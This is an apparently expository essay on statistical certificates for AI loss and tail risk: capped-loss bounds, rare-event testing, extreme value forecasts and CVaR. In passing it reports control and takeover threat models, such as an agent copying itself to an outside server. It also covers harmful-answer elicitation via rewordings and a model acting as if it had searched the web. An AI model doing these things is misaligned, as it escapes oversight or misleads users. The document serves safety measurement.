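A loss can keep growing above the threshold, but more slowly. Under squared error, the gradient with respect to the prediction is 20 times as large for a 200-hour error as for a 10-hour error. Under the Huber loss with a threshold of 10 hours, the two gradients are equal in size, and under a flat cap at 10 hours, the larger error has zero gradient. The Huber loss still increases with the size of the error. It averages 2 for model A and 20 for model B, so it ranks A higher, which is the wrong choice if the scanner was faulty.

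*Gradient clipping* shrinks any update above a set size. Menon and colleagues show that for a linear model trained on one example at a time, this amounts to replacing the steep part of the loss with a straight line. They also prove that a loss that grows linearly in the score can fail when labels are wrong. For some datasets that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, random label errors make the best classifier under such a loss no better than guessing. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with 40% corrupted labels, gradient clipping lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 56.7%. The partly Huberised loss resists wrong labels much better, but with a threshold of p = 0.1 it never exceeds 3.3 nats. Lowering a probability from 0.001 to zero adds only 0.01 nats, so this loss is almost as insensitive to severity as a flat cap.

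One can also train on the full loss and cap it only when computing the certificate. This is valid if the certificate covers every candidate model. Lotfi and colleagues did the equivalent for public language models by adding smoothing only after training.

A company also has to use the full loss to choose between models. With 10,000 deliveries, a cap at 10 hours and 95% confidence, the certificates on the capped loss are about 2.1 hours for model A and 1.2 hours for model B. If the island delays are real, a company that chooses the model with the lower certificate will deploy the worse one, even if it trained both without a cap.

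## What does a certificate on capped loss say about catastrophes?

A certificate on the capped loss limits how often a model's loss reaches the threshold. If a catastrophe is a loss far above the threshold, the certificate can show that catastrophes are rare, but it doesn't limit how large those losses are.

### How often the loss reaches the threshold

Suppose the expected capped loss is at most U. Every example whose loss reaches τ contributes exactly τ to that expectation, and every other example contributes at least zero. So τ·P(ℓ ≥ τ) can't exceed U, which is Markov's inequality again:

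P(ℓ ≥ τ) ≤ U/τ.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a fully connected MNIST network with a learnt prior and obtained a log-loss certificate of 0.0146, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The loss is 1 when the true class gets a probability of 0.00001 or less, so the randomized classifier gives the true class such a low probability on at most 1.46% of fresh examples. With ten classes, these examples are always misclassified, so the network's error certificate of 2.79% also limits how often they occur, but the log-loss certificate gives a limit about half as large.

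The same argument works for any level u below the threshold, where P(ℓ ≥ u) is at most U/u. Giving the true class a probability of 0.001 incurs 60% of the maximum loss, so the model gives it 0.001 or less on at most 2.4% of examples. The bound is weaker at lower loss levels. When the model misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, which is a loss of at least 0.06 on this scale. The log-loss certificate therefore limits the error rate only to 24%, far above the 2.79% from certifying errors directly.

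Markov's inequality is exact only when every loss is either zero or at least τ. Otherwise, losses between zero and τ also count toward U and loosen the limit. For a language model with an average log loss of 2 nats and a cap at 11.5, the limit on the probability of reaching the cap is at least 17%, even if the loss never reaches it.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because it also raises the certificate. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's penalty is proportional to τ, so dividing by τ leaves the penalty for a loss of width 1, which is 1.2% for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence. The frequency limit can't be lower than that at any threshold, even if every observed loss is zero.

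### Testing for the event itself

A better way to limit the frequency is to certify it directly, by scoring each use 1 if its loss reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The company could do this for spoiled medicines.

If a finished model has probability q of causing a threshold event per use, the chance of seeing no such event in n independent tests on fresh data is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about log(20)/n, or 3/n. A higher q would make a clean result less than 5% likely, so when no event occurs in testing, 3/n is an upper limit on q with 95% confidence.

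*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons of this rule and recommends it for n above 30. Keyhole surgery was spreading at the time, and some surgeons claimed no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

With no events in 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03%, one-fortieth of the best limit Hoeffding's inequality can give, 1.2%. One event in the sample raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

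For a finished model, the company doesn't have to choose the threshold in advance. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of future losses will exceed the largest loss in the sample. This is because the sample's largest loss is below the level reached by a share q of all losses only if all n sampled losses are below it. That has probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% when q = 3/n. If the largest of 10,000 delivery errors is 40 hours, then with 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of future errors will exceed 40 hours.

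Direct testing also works when the same data helped to choose the model, but the PAC-Bayes penalty then applies. Suppose none of the networks drawn for the MNIST certificate had given the true class a probability of 0.00001 or less on any of the 30,000 images. The bound that produced the 1.46% figure would then have put the rate of such events below 0.2%.

The capped certificate is still useful because a reader who has only the published number can derive a limit on how often losses reach the cap. The certificate also bounds the expected loss from outcomes below the cap, which a limit on frequency alone does not.

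### What a one-in-a-million claim requires

To certify that a threshold event happens less than once in a million uses, a company needs about three million independent tests with no events. If one event occurs, it needs 4.7 million tests in all.

A system that meets the target can fail this test. If its true rate is just under one in a million, three million tests have only about a 5% chance of being clean. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A system therefore has to be several times safer than the claim to be likely to pass.

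A 95% confidence level may also be too low, because a procedure that gives false certificates for 5% of samples is wrong far more often than once in a million. To reduce that failure probability to one in a million as well, the company has to replace log(20) with log(1,000,000), or 13.8, so it needs 13.8 million clean tests.

A certificate on capped log loss won't work for this purpose. With a probability floor of 0.00001, the expected loss would have to be at most 0.0000115 nats for Markov's inequality to give the needed bound, and no useful language model could achieve that on ordinary text.

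Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* observes that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets them. Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running continuously.

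### Two systems with the same certificate

Suppose two systems each have zero loss except once in 10,000 uses, when the loss reaches a threshold of 10. The loss in each of these events is 10 for system A and 10 million for system B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of threshold events | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Capped risk, τ = 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Full risk | 0.001 | 1,000 |
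| Expected total loss over a million uses | 1,000 | 1 billion |

Capped losses from the two systems follow the same distribution, so no certificate that uses only capped losses can distinguish the two systems. A direct test of the frequency can't distinguish them either.

In this example, the company could detect the difference by recording the uncapped losses. A sample of 10,000 uses has a 63% chance of containing at least one threshold event, and a single loss of 10 million would be hard to overlook. Anyone who publishes a certificate on capped loss should therefore also publish the largest uncapped losses.

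These records still can't put an upper limit on severity. Suppose the company has records of 100 threshold events, none with a loss above 50. By the rule for clean tests, up to 3% of such events could have losses above 50, and the records don't limit how far above. Setting a new threshold at 50 leads to the same problem at a higher level of loss.

### Why more data cannot bound the severity

For any sample size n, we can alter any distribution of losses by replacing each loss, with probability 1/(100n), with some very large number M. A sample of n examples then contains no replaced losses about 99% of the time, because (1 − 1/(100n))ⁿ is close to e^(−0.01). Samples with no replaced losses have exactly the same distribution as samples from the original.

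But the risk is now at least M/(100n), and M can be arbitrarily large. A larger sample doesn't help, because the same construction works for every n with a smaller probability and a larger M.

This rules out any useful certificate on the full risk that assumes nothing about the tail. Suppose a formula gives a valid 95% certificate for every distribution. For any number u, let s be the share of samples from the original distribution for which the formula gives at most u. For the altered distribution, that share is at least 0.99·s. If M is larger than 100n·u, the true risk exceeds u and all of those certificates are false. A valid formula can be wrong for at most 5% of samples, so s can't exceed about 5.05%. This holds for every u, so the formula must give an infinite answer for about 95% of samples, even if the original loss is always zero.

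Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general theorem in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Chen (2023) sets out the proof and its consequences in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. The theorem holds even if the statistician decides after each observation whether to collect another, so a company can't avoid it by testing until the results look convincing.

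Without assumptions about the distribution, no finite upper bound computed from the data is guaranteed to hold with even 1% probability, either for the variance or for the largest possible value. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) therefore describes moment assumptions as necessary, even though they may seem strong.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give a short proof of a two-sided version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. If the data can be arbitrarily large in both directions, an interval with a guaranteed 95% chance of containing the mean must have infinite expected length. Their proof also mixes in a tiny probability of a distant value.

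The theorem is consistent with the law of large numbers. The average loss approaches the risk as the sample grows, but the sample size at which it gets close depends on the unknown distribution. If the original loss in the construction is always zero, then 99% of samples contain only zeros. For these samples, the usual approximate interval, the average plus or minus two standard errors, is the single point zero and misses the true risk.

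### A lower limit needs no tail assumption

For non-negative losses, only the upper limit is impossible, since a large loss missing from the sample can only make the true risk higher.

Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that one such test, which statisticians had conjectured to be valid, works at every sample size. To test whether the mean loss could be m or less, one computes

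1 − t + t·ℓ/m

for each loss in the sample and multiplies the results together, choosing t between 0 and 1 to make the product as large as possible. If the mean really is at most m, the product reaches 20 for at most 5% of samples.

Suppose the ten parcel losses, which ranged from 0.2 to 40 hours, come from a sample of independent deliveries. For m = 1 hour, the largest product is 21.7, at t = 0.63. The company can reject a mean of one hour or less at the 5% level without assuming a limit on how long delays can get. But without such a limit, no calculation on these losses could show that the mean is below a thousand hours.

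Zhu and Duchi's introduction also mentions certifying that average spending stays within a budget, but their test can't do this without a known maximum for individual payments. The test may fail to reject "within budget" only because the sample missed the largest payments.

### When the tests don't match the uses

The frequency limit also has conditions, the first of which is that the tests are independent. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 prompts and makes 1,000 slightly reworded versions of each. If the model responds the same way to every version of a prompt, the three million tests contain only 3,000 independent results, and the limit is one in a thousand instead of one in a million.

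The second condition is that the distribution stays the same. Suppose 0.1% of test questions are about mixing household chemicals, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of those and to no others, so the overall rate is one in 100,000. If such questions make up 10% of the traffic after release, the rate rises to one in 1,000, although the model hasn't changed. People who want dangerous answers will also search for questions that produce them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers can partly address differences between test questions and real use with data from a trial release, but that this doesn't deal with later changes in how people use the model.

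A certificate also covers an average over uses, so the rate in one group can be much higher. The MNIST limit of 1.46% applies to all digits together. If one digit makes up a tenth of the images and accounts for every threshold event, the limit allows the event on 14.6% of that digit's images. For a medical model, the group might be patients with a rare condition. A developer can certify each group separately, but if a group makes up 1% of the data, the developer needs 100 times as much data overall to get the same limit for that group.

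### From one use to a million

A low probability per use can still make an event likely over a whole deployment. If threshold events occur independently with probability q, the chance of at least one in N uses is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

At a rate of one in a million, a million uses have a 63% chance of producing at least one event. The table applies the same calculation to the limits from clean tests.

| Clean tests | 95% limit on the rate per use | Expected events in a million uses, at that limit | Chance of at least one, at that limit |
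|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 | 95% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but clean tests alone can't show that. After n clean tests, the limit on the chance of any event in N further uses is 1 − 0.05^(N/n), which depends only on the ratio of uses to tests. If the two numbers are equal, the limit is 95%, which is nearly worthless. The company needs about 300 times as many tests as uses to bring the limit down to 1%. The MNIST certificate is much weaker than any row of the table, since a rate of 1.46% allows 14,600 threshold events in a million uses.

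Developers of language models usually test far fewer queries than their models handle in deployment. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand tests without an event give an upper limit of 0.3% on the event rate, which is consistent with three million events in a billion queries.

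Their remedy is to estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each query, which provides more information than recording whether one answer was harmful. They do this either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities of particular answers from the model. A query with a 0.001 probability of a harmful answer will almost always look safe after one answer, but 1,000 answers have a 63% chance of including a harmful one.

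They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the evaluation set. In their model of the tail, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor. For example, if the riskiest 1% of queries have probabilities of at least 0.00034 and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 0.0025, the negative logarithms are 8 and 6, which gives a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 4.5 and then 3.4, so the forecast for the riskiest query is about 0.011 among 10,000 queries and 0.034 among 100,000.

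Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances from Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk of the riskiest single query in 34% of tests, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to transformed probabilities from all the queries.

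These forecasts can alert a developer to failures that an ordinary test would miss, but they aren't certificates, because they depend on the tail keeping the same shape beyond the tested queries, and they fit that shape to only the ten highest scores. They also predict only whether a harmful answer will appear, so instructions that injure one person count the same as instructions that kill thousands.

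## What would it take to cover the losses above the cap?

A company needs a limit on the losses above the cap to turn a certificate on the capped loss into one on the full risk. The sample alone can't supply this limit, but the system's design or an assumption about the tail can.

### A ceiling on harm

Suppose the parcel company scores only lateness and sends a replacement whenever a parcel is 48 hours late. If the replacement always arrives within another 24 hours, no loss can exceed 72 hours. A cap at 72 then leaves every loss unchanged, so a certificate on the capped loss covers the full risk. For one fixed model and 10,000 deliveries, the Hoeffding penalty at 95% confidence is 0.88 hours.

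The delivery records aren't enough to confirm this ceiling, because they may not include the flood that closes every road. The ceiling must also apply to the harm itself. If the company limits its compensation to $100 per parcel, this caps its own loss, but a customer whose medicine never arrives can lose far more. Prediction smoothing has a similar weakness, since it puts a true ceiling on log loss but not on the harm a model's answers can do.

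AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, uses a version of this assumption. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

In the formal version, ρ is the most a single decision can change the expected total value, assuming the system makes aligned decisions afterward. The latency k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining on new data takes effect. The goal is for the total value over T decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T.

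The argument replaces the aligned system's decisions with the actual system's, one at a time. Each replacement changes the expected value by at most ρ, and the changes add up to the total shortfall. Training therefore only has to keep the average change small. If the inputs shift, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the loss becomes large. For convex losses, gradient descent achieves the √T rate. For neural networks, Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect something similar.

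Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and retraining takes effect 100 decisions later. Ignoring the constant, the permitted shortfall over 100 million decisions is about $1 million, or one cent per decision. If a bad decision could cost up to $1 billion, the permitted shortfall would be $10 million per decision, which would make the guarantee worthless.

Many important uses of AI are not low-stakes. Because ρ includes long-term consequences, a decision can violate the low-stakes assumption without causing any immediate loss, such as when an AI agent copies itself to an outside server. Christiano acknowledges that the assumption requires every AI system in the world to be unable to quickly corrupt its training or seize control from people. He treats low stakes as one part of the alignment problem and catastrophes as the other, and says it isn't clear how to formulate the second part. He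 also warns that things can go badly wrong through many small steps that people don't understand. An average-case guarantee covers such harm only if the loss measures it.

A developer can try to make the stakes low by design. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI system doing research for it is safe. One copy of the system answers questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Debate-based training is supposed to limit how often the system makes mistakes, and the restrictions are supposed to make that error rate tolerable.

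Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. Their ceiling also depends on what happens to the research paper, because resetting the datacentre doesn't undo a false result that the company has already used to judge the safety of its next model. The ceiling would have to cover every later use of the system's work. They also assume that the system isn't extremely superhuman.

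A cap on the loss from each failure doesn't limit the total loss if many failures happen together. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of linked claims at once. If 10,000 companies relied on the same flawed model and each lost that much, the total would be $4 trillion. The expected total is the same whether or not the failures coincide, so a certificate that bounds only the average loss wouldn't distinguish the two cases. The cap therefore has to apply to the combined losses that one flaw can cause.

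*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. A backstop would change who pays for the harm, but it wouldn't limit how large the harm could be.

### Several thresholds at once

A company with no ceiling on its losses can still divide the risk into layers, as insurers do. A loss adds to the layer between 100 and 1,000 hours only if it exceeds 100 hours, and it adds at most 900. The expected loss in that layer is therefore at most 900·P(ℓ > 100), and a direct test can bound this probability.

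Suppose the company tests a finished model on 10,000 deliveries. With each loss capped at 10 hours, the average loss is 1 hour. Twenty losses exceed 10 hours, two exceed 100 and none exceeds 1,000. The company makes four statements, one about the capped average and one about how often losses exceed each of the three levels. It allows each statement a 1.25% chance of failing, so all four hold together with 95% confidence.

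| Layer (hours) | Losses above its lower edge | Limit on their frequency | Limit on the layer's expected loss (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | – | – | 1.15 |
| 10 to 100 | 20 | 0.33% | 0.29 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2 | 0.081% | 0.73 |
| above 1,000 | 0 | 0.044% | none |

The first three layers add up to about 2.2 hours, which is a certificate on the loss capped at 1,000 hours. With a single cap at that level, Hoeffding's penalty alone would be 12.2 hours. The sharper kl inequality used for the MNIST certificates would do as well as the layers, giving about 2.1 hours if the average capped loss is 1.1 hours. The layers have the advantage of showing where the risk could lie. Here the layer from 100 to 1,000 hours could hold a third of the risk, although the sample contains only two losses in that range.

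The layer above 1,000 hours has no upper limit, so the sample alone can't bound its contribution to the risk. If 0.044% of deliveries exceed 1,000 hours by an average of 1,000 hours, they add 0.44 hours to the risk, but if the average excess is a million hours, they add about 440. Adding a level at 10,000 hours would raise the certificate by about 4 hours, because the sample doesn't support a frequency limit below 0.044%, and losses above 10,000 hours would still be uncovered. Each further tenfold step would add about ten times as much as the last. A moment bound would cover the top layer, and with m_2 = 100 it would add only 0.025 hours, but the company would have to justify that assumption.

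Testing high loss levels directly takes many samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer. It draws prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps the fraction with the most severe responses, and generates variations of those prompts that stay above the same severity. Each repetition raises the threshold. If each step keeps one tenth of the prompts and, after three steps, 20% reach the target level, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

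Eshra and colleagues used the method with as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. They tested ten open-weight models and, for long responses only, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and they warn that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The method gives an estimate rather than a certificate, and it doesn't determine the severity above the top threshold either.

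### Extending the tail beyond the data

*Extreme value theory* offers a model for the open layer. In many distributions, the losses above a high threshold u approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(ℓ > x, given that ℓ > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape γ sets how heavy the tail is. A positive γ gives a tail that falls as a power of the loss, γ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative γ means the loss has a finite maximum. Statisticians estimate both from the k largest observations (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*). A small k makes the estimates noisy, while a large k includes losses that are not extreme enough for the formula to fit.

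If γ is below 1, the average excess over u is σ/(1 − γ), so the cap removes an expected loss of P(ℓ > u)·σ/(1 − γ). Suppose 100 of 10,000 deliveries are more than 48 hours late, and the fit gives σ = 20 and γ = 0.5. The cap then removes an expected 0.4 hours per delivery. The standard error of γ is about 0.15, so plausible values run from 0.2 to 0.8. If σ stays at 20, the expected loss removed ranges from 0.25 to 1 hour over those values. With only 20 deliveries above the cap, the plausible range for γ would extend past 1, where the expected loss is infinite.

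These error ranges are valid only if the formula is right. In theory, the approximation improves as u rises, but we can't determine from the theory how high u must be for a given distribution.

Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory to forecast the riskiest queries. They converted each query's probability p of producing a harmful answer to the score −log(−log p) and assumed that the scores have an exponential tail. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten in 72% of all tests, some of which used only 100 evaluation queries. They tested deployments at most a thousand times as large as the evaluation set and always drew both from the same distribution.

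For most of these tests they measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed. They alter a model's internal activity so that it answers harmful requests more often, then reweight its answers by their probability under the original model. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

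Their results show how much a test can miss if it samples only one answer per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but when asked 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings.

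Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the unseen ones, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so versions of nearly every original request appeared in both sets, and the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used for the estimates. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would predict risk for new kinds of request or for a deployment a million times larger. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

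### When the forecasts fail

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the error in Jones and his co-authors' forecasts into several parts. Random noise usually makes the forecast too high. If the tail isn't exponential, the forecast can be too high or too low. If deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, the forecast is too low, because the line was fitted only to the other inputs.

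In a test on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast probability that a response begins with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

If the common inputs carry little information about some other kind of input, no forecaster can learn about that kind without seeing it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its highest risks lie close to the forecast. In a game where a small language model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leak far less likely. But a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When they left out a safeguard and trained with a fixed split of the prompts, the forecast improved while the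 highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

Testing a model on real conversations makes it less likely that the test will miss a kind of input. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next response. They used the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these responses to forecast its rate after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall, but simulation did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least half.

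The worst forecast was for how often the model uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They also note that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million; the chance is about 10%. Oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it could help, but not if a new ability causes failures that old conversations don't provoke.

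None of these forecasts covers the size of the harm. To forecast that, someone would have to fit the tail to measured harms, and the largest measured harms would have to resemble future ones.

### The mean of the worst losses

A company that cares mainly about bad outcomes can certify something other than the average. The *conditional value-at-risk* at level α, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction α of losses. It also equals the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

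t + E[max(ℓ − t, 0)]/α.

The minimum occurs when t is the loss that marks off the worst fraction α. For the ten parcels and α = 0.2, t is 2.5 hours, and the formula gives 2.5 + 3.75/0.2 = 21.25 hours, the average of the two largest losses, 2.5 and 40.

| α | CVaR (hours) | CVaR with losses capped at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary mean) | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 21.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 10 |

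A cap that does little harm to an estimate of the mean can make an estimate of CVaR much too low. Here the cap lowers the mean by 3 hours, but it lowers CVaR by 15 hours at α = 0.2 and by 30 hours at α = 0.1. In general, it lowers CVaR by the removed tail divided by α, as long as no more than a fraction α of losses exceed the cap. If more do, the capped CVaR equals the cap, however severe the losses above it are.

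Certifying the full CVaR also requires an assumption about the tail. Because the formula gives an upper bound for every t, the company can fix t in advance and certify the expected excess over t. The excess is never negative, so the one-sided inequality for uncapped losses applies. With m_2 = 100 and 10,000 deliveries, the margin on the expected excess is 0.24 hours at 95% confidence. Dividing by α = 0.01 gives a margin of 24 hours on the CVaR.

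The moment assumption alone limits the CVaR to √(m_2/α), which is 100 hours at α = 0.01. At α = 0.0001, this limit is 1,000 hours, while the margin from the data is about 2,400 hours, so the data do not tighten the bound. This happens whenever the worst fraction α corresponds to fewer than about six of the sampled losses.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study how well a company can choose a model by its CVaR. They assume that the expectation of ℓ^(1+λ) is at most M for every candidate, with λ between 0 and 1. The chosen model's CVaR then exceeds the best candidate's by an amount proportional to

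(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ)),

apart from terms for confidence and the complexity of the class. This is the rate for the ordinary risk, divided by α. They also prove that no method can improve on it in general. At α = 0.01, matching the margin for the ordinary mean takes 10,000 times as much data if λ = 1 and a million times as much if λ = 0.5.

Their bounds for the plain sample CVaR are too tight at very high confidence levels. In the earlier example of a million-hour loss on one delivery in ten billion, one sample in a million contains such a loss, which raises the sample CVaR at α = 0.5 to 200 hours. Yet their formula allows an error of only 1.6 hours at a failure probability of one in two million. A version that caps losses at (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)) avoids this problem by limiting the influence of any single loss, and the moment assumption limits how much loss the cap removes.

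Even when one model clearly has the lower true CVaR, a single record can decide which model looks better. Mulumudi and colleagues give a heavy-tailed example with two models where adding or removing one record reverses the choice. The probability of this shrinks only like n^(−λ), up to logarithmic factors. A company that selects models this way should check whether removing the largest loss from the sample changes its choice.
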